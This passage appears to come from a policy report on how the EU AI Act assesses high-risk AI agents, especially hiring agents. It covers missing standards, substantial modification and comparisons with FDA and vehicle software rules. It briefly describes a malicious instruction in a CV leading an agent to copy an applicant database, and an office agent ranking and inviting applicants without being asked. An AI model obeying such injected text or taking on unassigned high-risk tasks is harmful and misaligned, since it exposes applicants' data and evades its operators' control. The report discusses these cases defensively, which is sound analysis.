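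Under Annex VII, a notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and technical file. It can inspect the training and test data, ask for more tests, and run its own if the provider's are inadequate. If other means fail, it can also ask for access to the model and its parameters. A provider that rents its model from a developer would need the developer's help to grant this access. If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate, which lasts up to four years for systems in Annex III. The notified body also audits the quality management system periodically.

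Biometric systems, such as an agent that identifies people from camera images, are the only systems in Annex III that may need a notified body. The provider can choose internal control if it has fully applied either harmonised standards that cover the requirements or "common specifications", which are technical rules that the Commission can write itself. Otherwise it has to use a notified body. The delay in writing standards could therefore force the provider to pay for an outside assessment that it might have avoided.

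AI inside a regulated product is assessed under the law for that product instead. Schnurr's hospital system for estimating surgical risk would probably count as a medical device, so its manufacturer would follow the procedure in medical device law. The notified body for the device would check whether the system meets the AI Act's requirements as part of the same assessment. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only by also applying harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI requirements.

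The European Union's 2026 amending regulation narrows this route. AI does not count as a safety component merely because it is inside a regulated product. For example, a feature that only adds convenience or improves performance does not qualify. The Commission can also limit particular AI Act requirements where a product law already gives equivalent protection.

| System | Who carries out the assessment | Start date |
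|---|---|---|
| Hiring agent, or a system in six other Annex III areas | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric system, with standards or common specifications fully applied | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric system, without them or with only part of them | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in a regulated product | Whoever the product law names, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

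The Act's preamble justifies self-assessment on the grounds that product certifiers have limited experience with AI outside products, and that the risks are different in nature. It calls the arrangement suitable at least for an initial phase. The certifiers' inexperience is a reasonable ground, since an inexperienced assessor might add cost without finding many problems. But self-assessment is riskier for a hiring agent than for a kettle. A kettle's owner will soon complain about a shock, but an applicant whom the agent ranks unfairly sees only a rejection. The employer may not notice either, because it never meets the people the agent turned down.

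The Commission can later require notified bodies to assess systems used in hiring and the other self-assessed areas. It must first consider how well internal control is working and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

### The supply of notified bodies

The AI Act's rules on notified bodies have applied since August 2025, but the European Union acknowledged in 2026 that national conformity assessment frameworks were late. It is unclear how many notified bodies could assess a biometric agent today. Before planning a launch, a provider should look for a body with the right AI Act designation in NANDO, the Commission's database of designations under EU product laws.

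Existing notified bodies for medical devices and other products could add capacity, but they would still have to meet the AI Act's conditions, including those on independence and AI expertise. A shortage of notified bodies would have little effect on the hiring company, which assesses its own system, but it could stop a biometric provider from selling its system.

### Signing, marking and registering

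If the hiring agent passes the company's own assessment, the company signs an EU declaration of conformity. The declaration identifies the agent and lists any harmonised standards the company applied. Because the agent handles personal data, the declaration must also state that the agent complies with EU data protection law.

The provider then adds the CE marking. For software that customers use online, the marking can be digital, as long as people can easily find it through the agent's interface or a machine-readable code. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number appears next to the marking. On a hiring agent, a CE marking without a number means that the provider assessed the agent itself.

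Finally, the company registers itself and the agent in the EU database for high-risk systems. The entry includes the agent's intended purpose, a short description of the data it uses and how it works, the countries where it is available, and copies of the declaration and instructions. Most of the database is public, so job applicants and researchers can look up a hiring agent. Entries for law enforcement and migration go in a restricted section. A company based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before selling the agent there.

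### The standards that are still missing

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, from risk management to conformity assessment, and their joint committee, JTC 21, is writing them. CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline, in April 2025. The European Parliament's research service gives the next deadline as August 2025, while a timeline from the Council of the European Union gives it as August 2026. Only one of the standards, EN 18286, was ready by August 2026.

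In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took exceptional steps to finish the work by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes a disputed shortcut in which a small group works on six of the most delayed drafts. Once a draft is ready, national standards bodies and the public can comment on it in a public enquiry. If the result is positive, CEN and CENELEC can publish the standard without the usual final vote.

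The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the Commission will also now check draft standards earlier, before the public enquiry, to see whether each is suitable for listing. This should reduce the risk that CEN and CENELEC publish a standard that the Commission then refuses to list.

The European Parliament's research service recorded on 21 October 2026 that every requested standard except EN 18286 was still in development. The table gives the latest stage on record for each ("prEN" marks a draft):

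| Subject | Document | Article of the Act | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | 17 | Adopted in July 2026; listed in October |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | 9 | Sent to public enquiry in May 2026 |
| Logs | prEN 18229-1 | 12 | At public enquiry by June 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | 13 | In development |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | 14 | In development |
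| Accuracy and robustness | Number unclear | 15 | In development |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | 15 | Sent to public enquiry in May 2026 |
| Data quality | prEN 18284 | 10 | In development |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | 10 | In development |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | 43 | In development |

The numbers come mainly from a July data sheet on Luxembourg's quality portal, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). Accuracy and robustness are the hardest to trace. In January they had a separate draft, numbered 18229-2, according to Nannini and colleagues. By July a draft on transparency had that number, and the data sheet's selection of major drafts included none specifically on accuracy and robustness in general. This is a problem for the hiring company, because one of the first things a customer will ask is whether its agent ranks people correctly.

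Some of the technical detail will come from international standards. For logs, ISO/IEC 24970 provides the technical foundation, and prEN 18229-1 connects it to the Act (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*). ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft by June, so a provider could already design its logs around it with some confidence, but would not gain a presumption of conformity by doing so.

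### What the drafts say about autonomy and tools

Nannini and colleagues found that the January 2026 drafts, like the Act, have no separate category for agents. The risk management draft covers agents through its rule on autonomy and adaptiveness, but much less is public about how the drafts deal with tools. Most of the drafts were confidential at the time because they had not reached public enquiry, so Nannini and colleagues inferred from the Act what a standard would have to cover. For example, a cybersecurity standard for systems that use tools must cover what those tools may access. Their argument for enforcing an agent's privileges outside the language model rests largely on this inference and is not quoted from a draft.

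The paper reports that the cybersecurity draft explicitly flags open-ended code execution as a risk. A malicious instruction in a CV might cause a false booking if the hiring agent can only call a function that books interviews. If the agent can write and run any code, the same instruction might lead it to copy the whole applicant database. The provider can remove this risk, however the model behaves, by not letting the agent run code.

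The cybersecurity standard will cover only security problems specific to AI and leave other dangers to other rules, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page from DIN, the German standards institute. A stolen administrator password would probably fall outside the standard, even if the thief used it to give the agent more access. Nannini and colleagues found that the January draft did not yet reflect recent research on attacks against agents, including a list of the ten main risks by OWASP, a software security non-profit.

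Outsiders have since had a chance to point out such gaps. DIN took comments on the cybersecurity draft until 15 July 2026, and CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went to public enquiry in the same round. The committee may have changed either text in response, so the January wording may be out of date.

### Assessing an agent without the standards

The hiring company can still assess its agent while some standards are missing. For each requirement that no listed standard covers, it describes its own solution in the technical file. The company can follow EN 18286 for its quality management and use ISO/IEC 23894, ETSI's cybersecurity baseline and the public drafts as evidence of good practice for the rest. Of these documents, only EN 18286 would make an authority presume that the company complies.

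The hardest part is choosing limits. Suppose the company changes only the names on 1,000 CVs and 30 applicants drop off the shortlist. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and measures against bias, but it does not say whether 3% is acceptable. The company should set its limit before the test and record its reasons, so that it cannot adjust the limit to fit the result. It should also run the unchanged CVs several times to estimate how many of the 30 may have dropped off by chance. An authority could still decide later that the limit was too lenient.

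The company has until December 2027, so it could wait for the remaining standards. But it would be unwise to put off testing as well, because collecting suitable data and fixing any problems may take months. The first editions of the standards may also be replaced soon. CEN-CENELEC says that if it skips the final vote on a standard, it will address comments from the public enquiry in the next version, which JTC 21 will start preparing as soon as the first is published.

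## Which later changes require a new assessment?

Under the AI Act, a company that has assessed its hiring agent and put it on sale must assess it again only if it makes a "substantial modification." Whether a change is substantial depends partly on its effects and partly on whether the company planned for it in the original assessment, so the same change could require a new assessment from one company but not from another.

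The rules are in *Article 3*, *Article 43* and *Article 25* of the Act, which the European Commission publishes online. They will affect hiring agents from December 2027, when the high-risk requirements apply.

### The legal test

Under Article 3(23), a change to an AI system is a substantial modification if it meets all of these conditions:

- It happens after the system has gone on the market or into service.
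- It is "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that the provider carried out.
- It either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the intended purpose that the assessment covered.

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the current deployer keeps using the system. This is stricter than the general product rules, under which a modified product counts as new only if someone supplies it again or puts it into service. An employer that substantially modifies its own hiring agent has to assess it again even if nobody else will use it.

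The same paragraph exempts some changes to high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on sale. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial if the provider determined them by the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical file. Recital 128 of the Act describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". An agent that saves notes and acts on them seems to fit this description, but replacing the agent's model does not seem to. A provider may still be able to plan for a replacement, because under Article 3(23) a change foreseen in the first assessment is not substantial.

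The preamble calls for a new assessment whenever a change "may affect" compliance, and gives a new operating system as an example, but the article requires one only when the change actually affects compliance. A provider following the article could therefore test the new version of its agent first and reassess only if the tests showed an effect on compliance, rather than whenever there was a risk of one. This approach is defensible because the article is the binding text, but the provider would need good tests to support it.

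A provider or deployer could work through the rules in this order:

1. **Is the system already high-risk?** If not, the only question is whether the change gives it a high-risk purpose. If it does, the system needs a full first assessment. If it doesn't, the Act requires no assessment.
2. **Did the first assessment cover this change and its effects?** If so, and the results stay within the limits in the technical file, the change is not substantial.
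3. **Does the change modify the purpose that the assessment covered?** If so, the system needs a new assessment.
4. **Does the change affect compliance with any high-risk requirement, such as accuracy, logging or human oversight?** If so, the system needs a new assessment. If not, the provider updates the technical file and carries on.

The online shop's refund agent never gets past the first question, so its provider can change it without assessing anything under the Act.

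A different test applies to hiring agents already on sale before December 2027. The 2026 amending regulation brings them under the high-risk rules once their design changes significantly. It makes no exception for planned changes, and the provider may not have had an earlier assessment under the Act in which to plan them.

### Who has to do the new assessment

Usually the provider makes the change and reassesses the system. But under Article 25, a deployer or anyone else who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. The same applies to anyone who gives a high-risk purpose to an AI system that was not high-risk, or puts their own name on a high-risk system already on the market.

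The original provider then stops being the provider of that specific system, but it must help the new provider. The 2026 amendments specify that this help includes sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. They also allow authorities to fine a company that doesn't cooperate. A company can avoid these duties by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. According to Schnurr, it is unclear whether that company must still help under the separate rules for component suppliers.

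Schnurr also finds no direct duty on the new provider to tell the old one about the modification. A software vendor could therefore keep updating a system without either the vendor or its customer realising that the customer is now legally responsible for it.

### Where the test comes from

Before the AI Act, the Commission's Blue Guide had a version of this test for products such as kettles. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements, has a definition much like the AI Act's. A change after sale meets that definition if it affects compliance with the law's essential requirements or modifies the purpose for which the manufacturer assessed the product. A similar definition in the EU's new Machinery Regulation will apply from January 2027.

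Schnurr reduces the Blue Guide's version to a rule of thumb. A change is substantial if it takes a product beyond its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk, and so makes new protective measures necessary. Draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act applies much the same idea to software updates, based on whether an update opens new ways to attack the product or changes how likely or harmful a known risk is. By this reasoning, fixing a bug in a hiring agent's calendar tool would be routine, while letting the agent run its own code would probably be substantial.

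The Blue Guide also doesn't require the manufacturer to repeat tests or rewrite documents for aspects of the product that the change doesn't affect. This saves less work for an agent's provider than for a machine tool maker who replaces a guard rail, because a new language model could affect accuracy, bias and security at once, and the provider would have to run most of the tests again to find out.

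None of these tests has a numerical threshold, but the rules for general-purpose models do. According to *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, a company can become the provider of a new model if its modification uses about a third of the computing power used to train the original. This threshold is easy to check but would be a poor test for agents, because adding a payment tool or rewriting an agent's instructions requires no training.

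### One hiring system, five changes

Schnurr applies the test to a retailer that buys a high-risk system for screening job applications. The vendor's assessment covered ranking candidates for entry-level shop jobs against a defined set of skills. The retailer and the vendor might then change the system in several ways.

**Promotions and video analysis.** The retailer's HR department starts using the system to evaluate employees for promotion. It adds performance reviews and attendance records, which the vendor never used for training or validation, and a feature that analyses candidates' videos and recommends who would suit the job. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the first assessment didn't anticipate it. The Act lists promotion as a separate high-risk use, and the new data and the video feature could each affect the system's performance. The retailer would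 become the provider and need its own quality management system, technical file and CE marking.

**More kinds of job.** The retailer uses the unchanged system for every job it advertises, from accountants to lorry drivers. Whether the system needs a new assessment depends on whether this modifies its intended purpose. Schnurr thinks a move from one listed use to another can be presumed substantial, but finds the law unclear when a purpose expands within the same listed use. The Act's definition of intended purpose includes the "specific context and conditions of use", which suggests that a system assessed for shop assistants has a new purpose when it ranks accountants. But Article 3(23) requires a change to the system, and the retailer has changed only what it uses the system for. Even if no new assessment is required, the retailer would probably be breaching its duty to follow the vendor's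 instructions.

The HR department's periodic retraining on recent applications may slightly shift the system's performance between demographic groups. Whether this requires a new assessment depends on what changes the first assessment planned for and whether the results stay within them. Suppose the vendor's technical file allows this retraining as long as the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates stays below two percentage points. A one-point gap would be within the plan, but a five-point gap from the same routine would be outside it and would probably affect compliance.

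**New settings.** The HR department uses the vendor's settings page to change how much each skill counts and to lower the score needed for the shortlist. The code and training data are unchanged, but different people now get interviews. Whether this change requires a new assessment depends on whether the vendor assessed the system at these settings. The settings page suggests that the vendor expected customers to make changes, but the vendor may have tested only part of the range it offers, such as 60 to 80 on a slider that runs from 0 to 100. A retailer that wants to avoid becoming a provider should ask for the tested range in writing.

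If a vendor replaces a system's underlying general-purpose model and the system's accuracy changes significantly, Schnurr says the need for a new assessment depends on whether the update was anticipated in the first assessment or falls under the exemption for learning systems. The exemption is a weak argument, since the system has not learned anything. The vendor would do better to show that it planned the replacement. A statement in the technical file that the vendor may update the model from time to time should not be enough, because it does not describe the effects of an update. A more convincing plan would list the tests that any new model must pass and the scores it must reach.

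The vendor might also want to try the new model on a few real applicants first. Companies often do this by giving a random share of users the new version and comparing the results. Schnurr points out that such a trial could count either as development work or as deploying a modified system, and that in the second case the vendor might need a new assessment before starting. The Act has a separate procedure for testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions, but it requires a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved, which applicants have not given if they don't know which version ranked them.

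Changes in how people work with the system may also require a new assessment. Schnurr's list of changes that could alter a system's risks includes new arrangements for human oversight. If the retailer's recruiters stop reading rejections before the system sends them, applicants lose a protection that the vendor may have relied on in its assessment, even though the software hasn't changed.

### When an agent takes on a new purpose by itself

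All five changes start from an assessed system, which provides a baseline for comparing the new version. Many office agents have no such baseline because they were not sold for a high-risk use.

According to Schnurr, a company that builds a CV-ranking tool on a general-purpose AI system becomes the provider, even if it changes nothing technical, because it has given the system a high-risk purpose. The case is less clear when a company gives all its employees a general assistant and some people in HR use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates' degrees but still rank the candidates themselves. A strict reading could turn thousands of employers into providers of high-risk systems because of what a few employees do with an ordinary office tool.

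Agents make it harder to decide when a new assessment is needed, because they can take on high-risk tasks that nobody assigned. Suppose a manager asks a general office agent to "get the warehouse team back to full strength by March". The agent finds the applicant database, ranks the candidates and invites six of them to interview. Ranking job applicants is a high-risk use under the EU AI Act, but the manager never asked for it and the provider never offered the agent for hiring. Article 25 of the Act makes a company responsible when it modifies a system's purpose. Schnurr considers this rule poorly suited to an agent whose purpose emerges from its own behaviour.

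Limiting the agent's access would avoid much of this uncertainty. An agent that cannot open the applicant database cannot rank the people in it. If an employer grants access, that is a deliberate choice an authority can examine, and it is a better basis for assigning responsibility than trying to work out the agent's goal.

### Four linked hospital systems

Schnurr's hospital example shows a different gap. Four high-risk systems have each passed their own assessment. An update makes one vendor's surgical risk estimates more accurate for elderly patients, but it also affects the other three systems, directly or indirectly.

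| System | Job | What the update changes | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Estimates the risk of death and complications before surgery | The model's calibration | Probably not, because the vendor planned it |
| B | Suggests doses of anaesthetic | Nothing in the system, but the estimates it receives from A | Hard to find one, since nobody changed B |
| C | Warns ward staff when a patient's condition worsens | Nothing in the system, but the estimates it receives from A | Hard to find one, since nobody changed C |
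| D | Helps allocate beds and plan discharges | Nothing in the system, but the warnings it receives from C | Hard to find one, since nobody changed D |

A more accurate risk estimate could make patients less safe, even when every system works as its vendor intended. Suppose the old version of system A overestimated the risk for many people over 80. System C uses tighter alarm thresholds for high-risk patients, so these people got an extra margin of safety that nobody had planned. After the update, an 82-year-old woman moves from the high-risk group to the middle one, so her alarm sounds later. System C also reports a lower chance that her condition will worsen, so system D may suggest sending her home sooner.

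The legal test applies to changes in a particular system, but the added risk comes from the connections between systems. One could treat the whole pathway as a single system with the hospital as its provider, since the hospital linked the parts. However, the hospital may know little about how each part works, and Schnurr finds it unclear how to divide responsibility between the vendors and the organisation that connects their products.

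The Act offers some protection. Its definition of foreseeable misuse includes interaction with other AI systems, so the vendors should consider such links in their risk analysis. Providers must also monitor their systems after sale. But these duties help only if system C's vendor learns about the update, and according to Schnurr, the Act contains little on how companies should notify one another. The vendor of system C could protect itself by stating which versions of system A it has tested with, and by having its software alert staff when incoming scores no longer look like those in the tests.

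The same thing can happen with office agents. A hiring agent might rely on another company's agent to check qualifications. An update that makes those checks stricter could remove foreign graduates from the shortlist, even though nobody changed the hiring agent.

### Drift that nobody can trace

Unlike the earlier examples, behavioural drift may begin without an event such as an update or a new setting. Nannini and colleagues think this makes it difficult to distinguish adaptation that the provider anticipated from substantial modification. They also think that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently comply with the Act.

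Under Article 43(4), the exemption for learning systems covers only changes that the provider determined in advance. A provider that doesn't know how its agent has changed cannot show that the exemption still applies. It also cannot say when the exemption stopped applying, so it has no date on which to stop selling the agent and start a new assessment.

But drift can be "untraceable" in two senses. In the first, the provider can measure the change but not explain it. Suppose it gives the hiring agent the same 400 old applications every week and compares the shortlists with those in the technical file. If the differences stay within the limits, the provider has evidence that the agent still complies, even if nobody can tell which saved note moved a candidate from fifth place to eighth. The Act requires logs that help people trace risky situations, but not a full explanation of every change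 in a ranking.

In the other sense, nobody notices the change, and the conclusion of Nannini and colleagues is hard to avoid. Weekly tests reduce this danger without removing it. If none of the 400 old applications comes from someone returning from parental leave, an agent might treat them all as before and still have started marking such people down. Memory adds a practical problem, because each employer's copy of the agent has its own notes, so tests on the provider's copy would reveal little about the others.

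A provider can also prevent much of the drift by erasing the agent's notes after each vacancy, having a person approve new notes, or requesting a fixed version of the model. The agent would then adapt less to each employer, which some customers would dislike. The argument therefore rules out certain designs, at least until better tests exist, but still allows a high-risk agent that changes only in ways its provider can check.

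### How broadly to define the first assessment

Because planned changes are exempt, a provider has a reason to plan for as many as it can. Schnurr calls this a strategic choice, since the scope of the first assessment determines who pays for later ones. If the hiring system vendor's assessment covers all job roles, yearly retraining and a wide range of settings, the retailer can make any of these changes without becoming a provider. If it covers only entry-level shop jobs, the retailer must pay to have any other use assessed.

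A broad assessment is useful if the evidence is equally broad. A vendor that has tested its hiring agent on applicants for accounting and lorry-driving jobs has made those applicants safer, and its customers know how they may use the agent. But a vendor could list many future changes and test few of them. Because providers of hiring agents assess their own systems, this might go unnoticed until an authority asked for the technical file. One safeguard is to accept a planned change only if the file states the change's limits and the test for them. The wording of Article 43(4) supports this for learning systems, since the provider must determine in advance the changes to both the system and its performance.

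Small updates can also add up to a large change. Suppose a vendor releases ten updates, and each lowers the system's accuracy for applicants over 50 by half a percentage point. Each update looks minor compared with the version before it, but after the tenth, the system is five points less accurate for these applicants than the version the vendor assessed. Schnurr suggests that the Commission consider, as a backstop, periodic checks on whether a series of minor updates has added up to a substantial modification.

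The Act arguably supports this approach already, because Article 3(23) refers to the initial assessment and not to the latest version, but it sets no fixed time for making the comparison. Schnurr is wary of the extra burden and argues that routine updates should generally stay outside the regime, so that companies are not afraid to improve their systems. That concern is reasonable, because a provider might delay a security fix to avoid paperwork. The position also suits large technology companies, and CERRE acknowledges that members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared. A provider that keeps its original tests could do the periodic check with little extra work, by running them on the current version and comparing the scores.

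### The missing guidelines

*Article 96* of the Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on how the substantial modification test works in practice. Interoperable Europe's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act through clear guidance* (2026) reported in January that the AI Office was drafting guidance on the Act, with work on a range of practical issues due during the year. A list of the Commission's planned guidelines, reproduced in EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, includes a separate document on substantial modification. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published that document, even as a draft.

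Schnurr wants the guidelines to include general criteria, a list of the parts of a system that can change, and examples of changes that do and don't count. The examples would probably help most. EU guidance on medical devices already includes such examples for software, along with a flowchart. An engineer could use something similar to decide whether a new system prompt needs legal review. Schnurr is open to numerical thresholds where they are feasible and don't favour one technology over another.

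Until the guidelines appear, a provider can prepare by keeping the exact version it assessed, along with the tests and their results. It will need these records to answer almost any question about a later change, whatever criteria the Commission sets.

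## How do regulators of medical devices, vehicles and aircraft handle changing software?

Makers of medical scanners, cars and aircraft have updated safety-related software for years, and their regulators control these updates in different ways. In the US, a medical device maker can get a list of future changes approved together with the device. Vehicle regulators audit how a carmaker manages its updates, and for self-driving cars they are adding a requirement that the maker keep a safety argument up to date. European aviation guidance on machine learning covers only models that stop learning before they are used. These methods all assume the product has a known job, which is much less true of a general office agent.

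### The FDA's change plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a company to apply again before it changes a device's intended use or modifies the device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If the device contains AI, the company might have to apply again each time it retrains the model.

A predetermined change control plan lets a company make planned changes to a device without applying to the FDA again. The company lists the changes it expects to make and the tests that each must pass, and the FDA reviews the list together with the device. The first plans appeared as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), several years before Congress authorised them.

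The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan should contain. The agency issued the current version of this guidance in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

- **Description of modifications.** The company lists each planned change and how it will affect the device's performance. It states how often it expects to make changes, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
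- **Modification protocol.** The company explains how it will collect new data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It sets the pass marks in advance. If a new version fails and the company can't resolve the failure, it must record this and leave the change out.
- **Impact assessment.** The company weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, and explains how the tests in the protocol will keep the device safe.

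The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the company can test. For example, a plan might let a lung-scan tool accept images from another make of scanner, but it could not let the tool diagnose a different disease, because every change has to stay within the device's intended use. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new application.

The guidance also deals with small updates that add up to a large change. The company should compare each new version with the original device as well as with the previous version.

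Companies have a strong reason to follow their plans, because selling a device after departing from its plan would generally break federal law, and the FDA can have the device seized or ask a court to stop sales. The EU AI Act also exempts changes that a provider planned in advance. However, the provider of a hiring agent judges its own plan, while the FDA reviews a device maker's plan before the maker can use it.

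### One device and its first update

Fibresolve, made by the Californian company Imvaria, analyses CT scans of the lungs. It helps specialists diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a serious scarring disease, before they resort to a biopsy. Its output is either "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive".

The original evidence was mixed. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* describes a test on 300 patients, 137 of whom had scans detailed enough for the device's approved use. Among those 137, Fibresolve flagged 55% of the patients who had the disease, while a panel of experts working without biopsy results identified 20%. But it also wrongly flagged 18% of the patients who didn't have the disease, compared with 5% for the experts. The FDA objected that the way the company had set its targets favoured the device, and concluded that Fibresolve offered "a small probable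 benefit". Because the scans dated from 2005 to 2018, the FDA also required a further study using modern ones.

In November 2025 the FDA (2025) cleared a version of Imvaria's Fibresolve with a change plan. The plan lets Imvaria change the model's architecture, add training data, and add inputs such as the patient's age, sex and lung function. Imvaria must keep the original CT input, and each new version must perform about as well as before or better.

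The company then used the plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, report on a second version that combines the original model with a new one. The new model also uses age, sex and a breathing measurement. If those details are missing, the software falls back on the original model. The researchers, who include Imvaria's chief executive, ran both versions on the same 300 patients:

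| Measure | Limit | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom the software flags (sensitivity) | Above 30% | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Patients without it whom the software leaves unflagged (specificity) | Above 80% | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| Change in sensitivity | No more than 10 points worse | – | 3.6 points better (95% interval: 1.2 worse to 9.1 better) |
| Change in specificity | No more than 10 points worse | – | 1.4 points better (95% interval: 0.5 worse to 3.7 better) |

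The company needs statistical confidence that the true figure is above the 30% limit, so by a rough calculation the new version had to flag about 33 of the 83 patients with the disease, or 40%. A fixed minimum like this is important because, according to the FDA's summary, a version with a changed architecture is compared with the prior version. If that were the only test, several updates in a row could each lose a few points and still pass.

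The results show that version 2 is not much worse than version 1, but not that it is better, since the two versions gave the same answer for 96.7% of patients and the remaining difference could be chance. Neither version did well on patients whose lungs still worked normally, flagging only 11.8% of those with the disease.

The evidence for the update also had the same weakness as the original evidence. The FDA had doubted whether scans from 2005 to 2018 represented modern ones, and version 2 passed its test on the same scans. An approved plan is therefore only as reliable as its test, which the company may use many times.

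Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues write that the FDA approved the plan as part of the original authorisation, but the FDA describes the 2025 version as an update to include a plan. The date matters for checking whether a company set its limits before it saw the results.

### How common the plans are

Most AI devices still have no plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices the FDA cleared or approved in 2024 (16.7%) had one. Just over half of those 28 were in radiology, where a company can often test a new model on stored images.

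*AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring medical AI after its release, reports that by June 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning. It describes those on the market as generally locked, meaning they don't learn during use. Companies could in principle include continuous learning in a plan. The FDA says it will consider plans for automatic updates. It suggests that companies set clear boundaries on what an update can change, and recommends that they discuss such plans with the agency before applying.

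The European Commission has proposed adding similar plans to EU medical device law. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* says that the cost of reassessment often leads companies to sell AI devices with a static model. Change plans would help only partly, because they cover only changes that a company can foresee when it applies. The paper says that foreseeing changes is often impossible for innovative devices.

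Outsiders also have trouble checking how a device performs after an update. Only 26 of the 168 public summaries from 2024 reported patients' race or ethnicity, so a researcher would usually have no published baseline to show whether an update had made a device less accurate for one group. *AEGIS* adds that the FDA's database of adverse events does not capture gradual losses of accuracy, because companies do not have to report them.

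### Generative devices and agents

In August 2026 the FDA asked for advice on medical devices that use generative AI, which can accept almost any question and give different answers to the same one. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, does not set or propose policy. According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the paper drew more than 500 comments, which offered competing advice. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.

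The paper rates risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. A tool that calculates a patient's risk of heart disease would rank lower than one that tells the patient whether to go to hospital. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that a conversation can also move from the lower-risk category to the higher one if a chatbot starts with general information and becomes more directive.

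Since nobody can test every question a patient might ask, the FDA is considering an approach modelled on how doctors qualify. The company would first test the device's knowledge, safety behaviour and reliability on standard cases. It would then test the device in more realistic conditions, for example by running it alongside normal care without showing its answers to staff. Both stages would test the finished device, not the language model alone.

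According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the tests for agents would check whether they plan within safe limits, recognise when a tool has failed, and pause for a person before an irreversible action. A hiring agent could face much the same tests. The FDA asks whether medical agents need extra evaluation and oversight, but it has not proposed separate rules for them.

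For devices built on rented language models, the FDA asks how device makers should detect an update by the model's developer, and suggests contracts and technical controls as possible answers. It also proposes a voluntary file in which the developer could give the agency confidential information, including any commitment to announce updates. Device makers could refer to this file in their applications. The FDA acknowledges that developers have limited incentive to disclose this information.

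The most disputed idea is to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The company might repeat its original tests at intervals, have clinicians review a sample of real answers, and watch for declining performance. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, has argued for this since 2024. It says a study before launch measures one version at one moment, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that FDA guidance already allows some exchange of this kind, but that the agency has been reluctant to make it.

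That reluctance is reasonable because monitoring finds a dangerous error only after the device has made it with a real patient. The exchange makes more sense where staff can catch and reverse mistakes. Lenz also identifies a gap in the quality rules. A design change triggers new checks after release, but a generative device's performance may drift without any distinct change to trigger them.

### Auditing how carmakers update software

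UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, sets rules for vehicle software updates in countries that apply it. It covers, for example, an overnight update that changes how cars brake for pedestrians. The EU has required compliance for new types of vehicle since July 2022 and for all new vehicles since July 2024.

The regulation mainly covers the carmaker's process for updating software. Before a new type of vehicle can be approved, the company needs a software update management system, a set of procedures for planning, checking, recording and delivering updates. An approval authority, or a technical organisation working for it, audits these procedures. The certificate lasts up to three years.

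For each update, the carmaker must work out which vehicles will receive it, whether it is compatible with their other parts, and whether it affects anything that an authority has approved. A new navigation map probably wouldn't affect anything approved, but a change to the brakes might, and the carmaker would then have to go back to the authority. If an update fails halfway, the vehicle must be able to return to its previous software or enter a safe state.

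Regulation 156 also introduced an identification number, RXSWIN, for approved software. The X stands for the number of another UN regulation, so R79SWIN identifies the software relevant to the steering rules in Regulation 79. When a change to that software requires a new or extended approval, the identification number changes. An inspector can read it through the car's diagnostic port and compare it with the approval documents.

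Agents have nothing similar yet. The identity records NIST is considering could serve the same purpose if they included the versions of the model, instructions and tools.

The audit has limits because Regulation 156 doesn't specify how well a car must brake. Other regulations do, such as Regulation 152, which sets maximum impact speeds for emergency braking in standard tests. The process audit works because it makes the carmaker check against these measurable requirements. Few such requirements exist for an office agent, so auditing its provider's updates would have some of the same weakness as certifying the provider under ISO/IEC 42001.

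### Safety cases for self-driving cars

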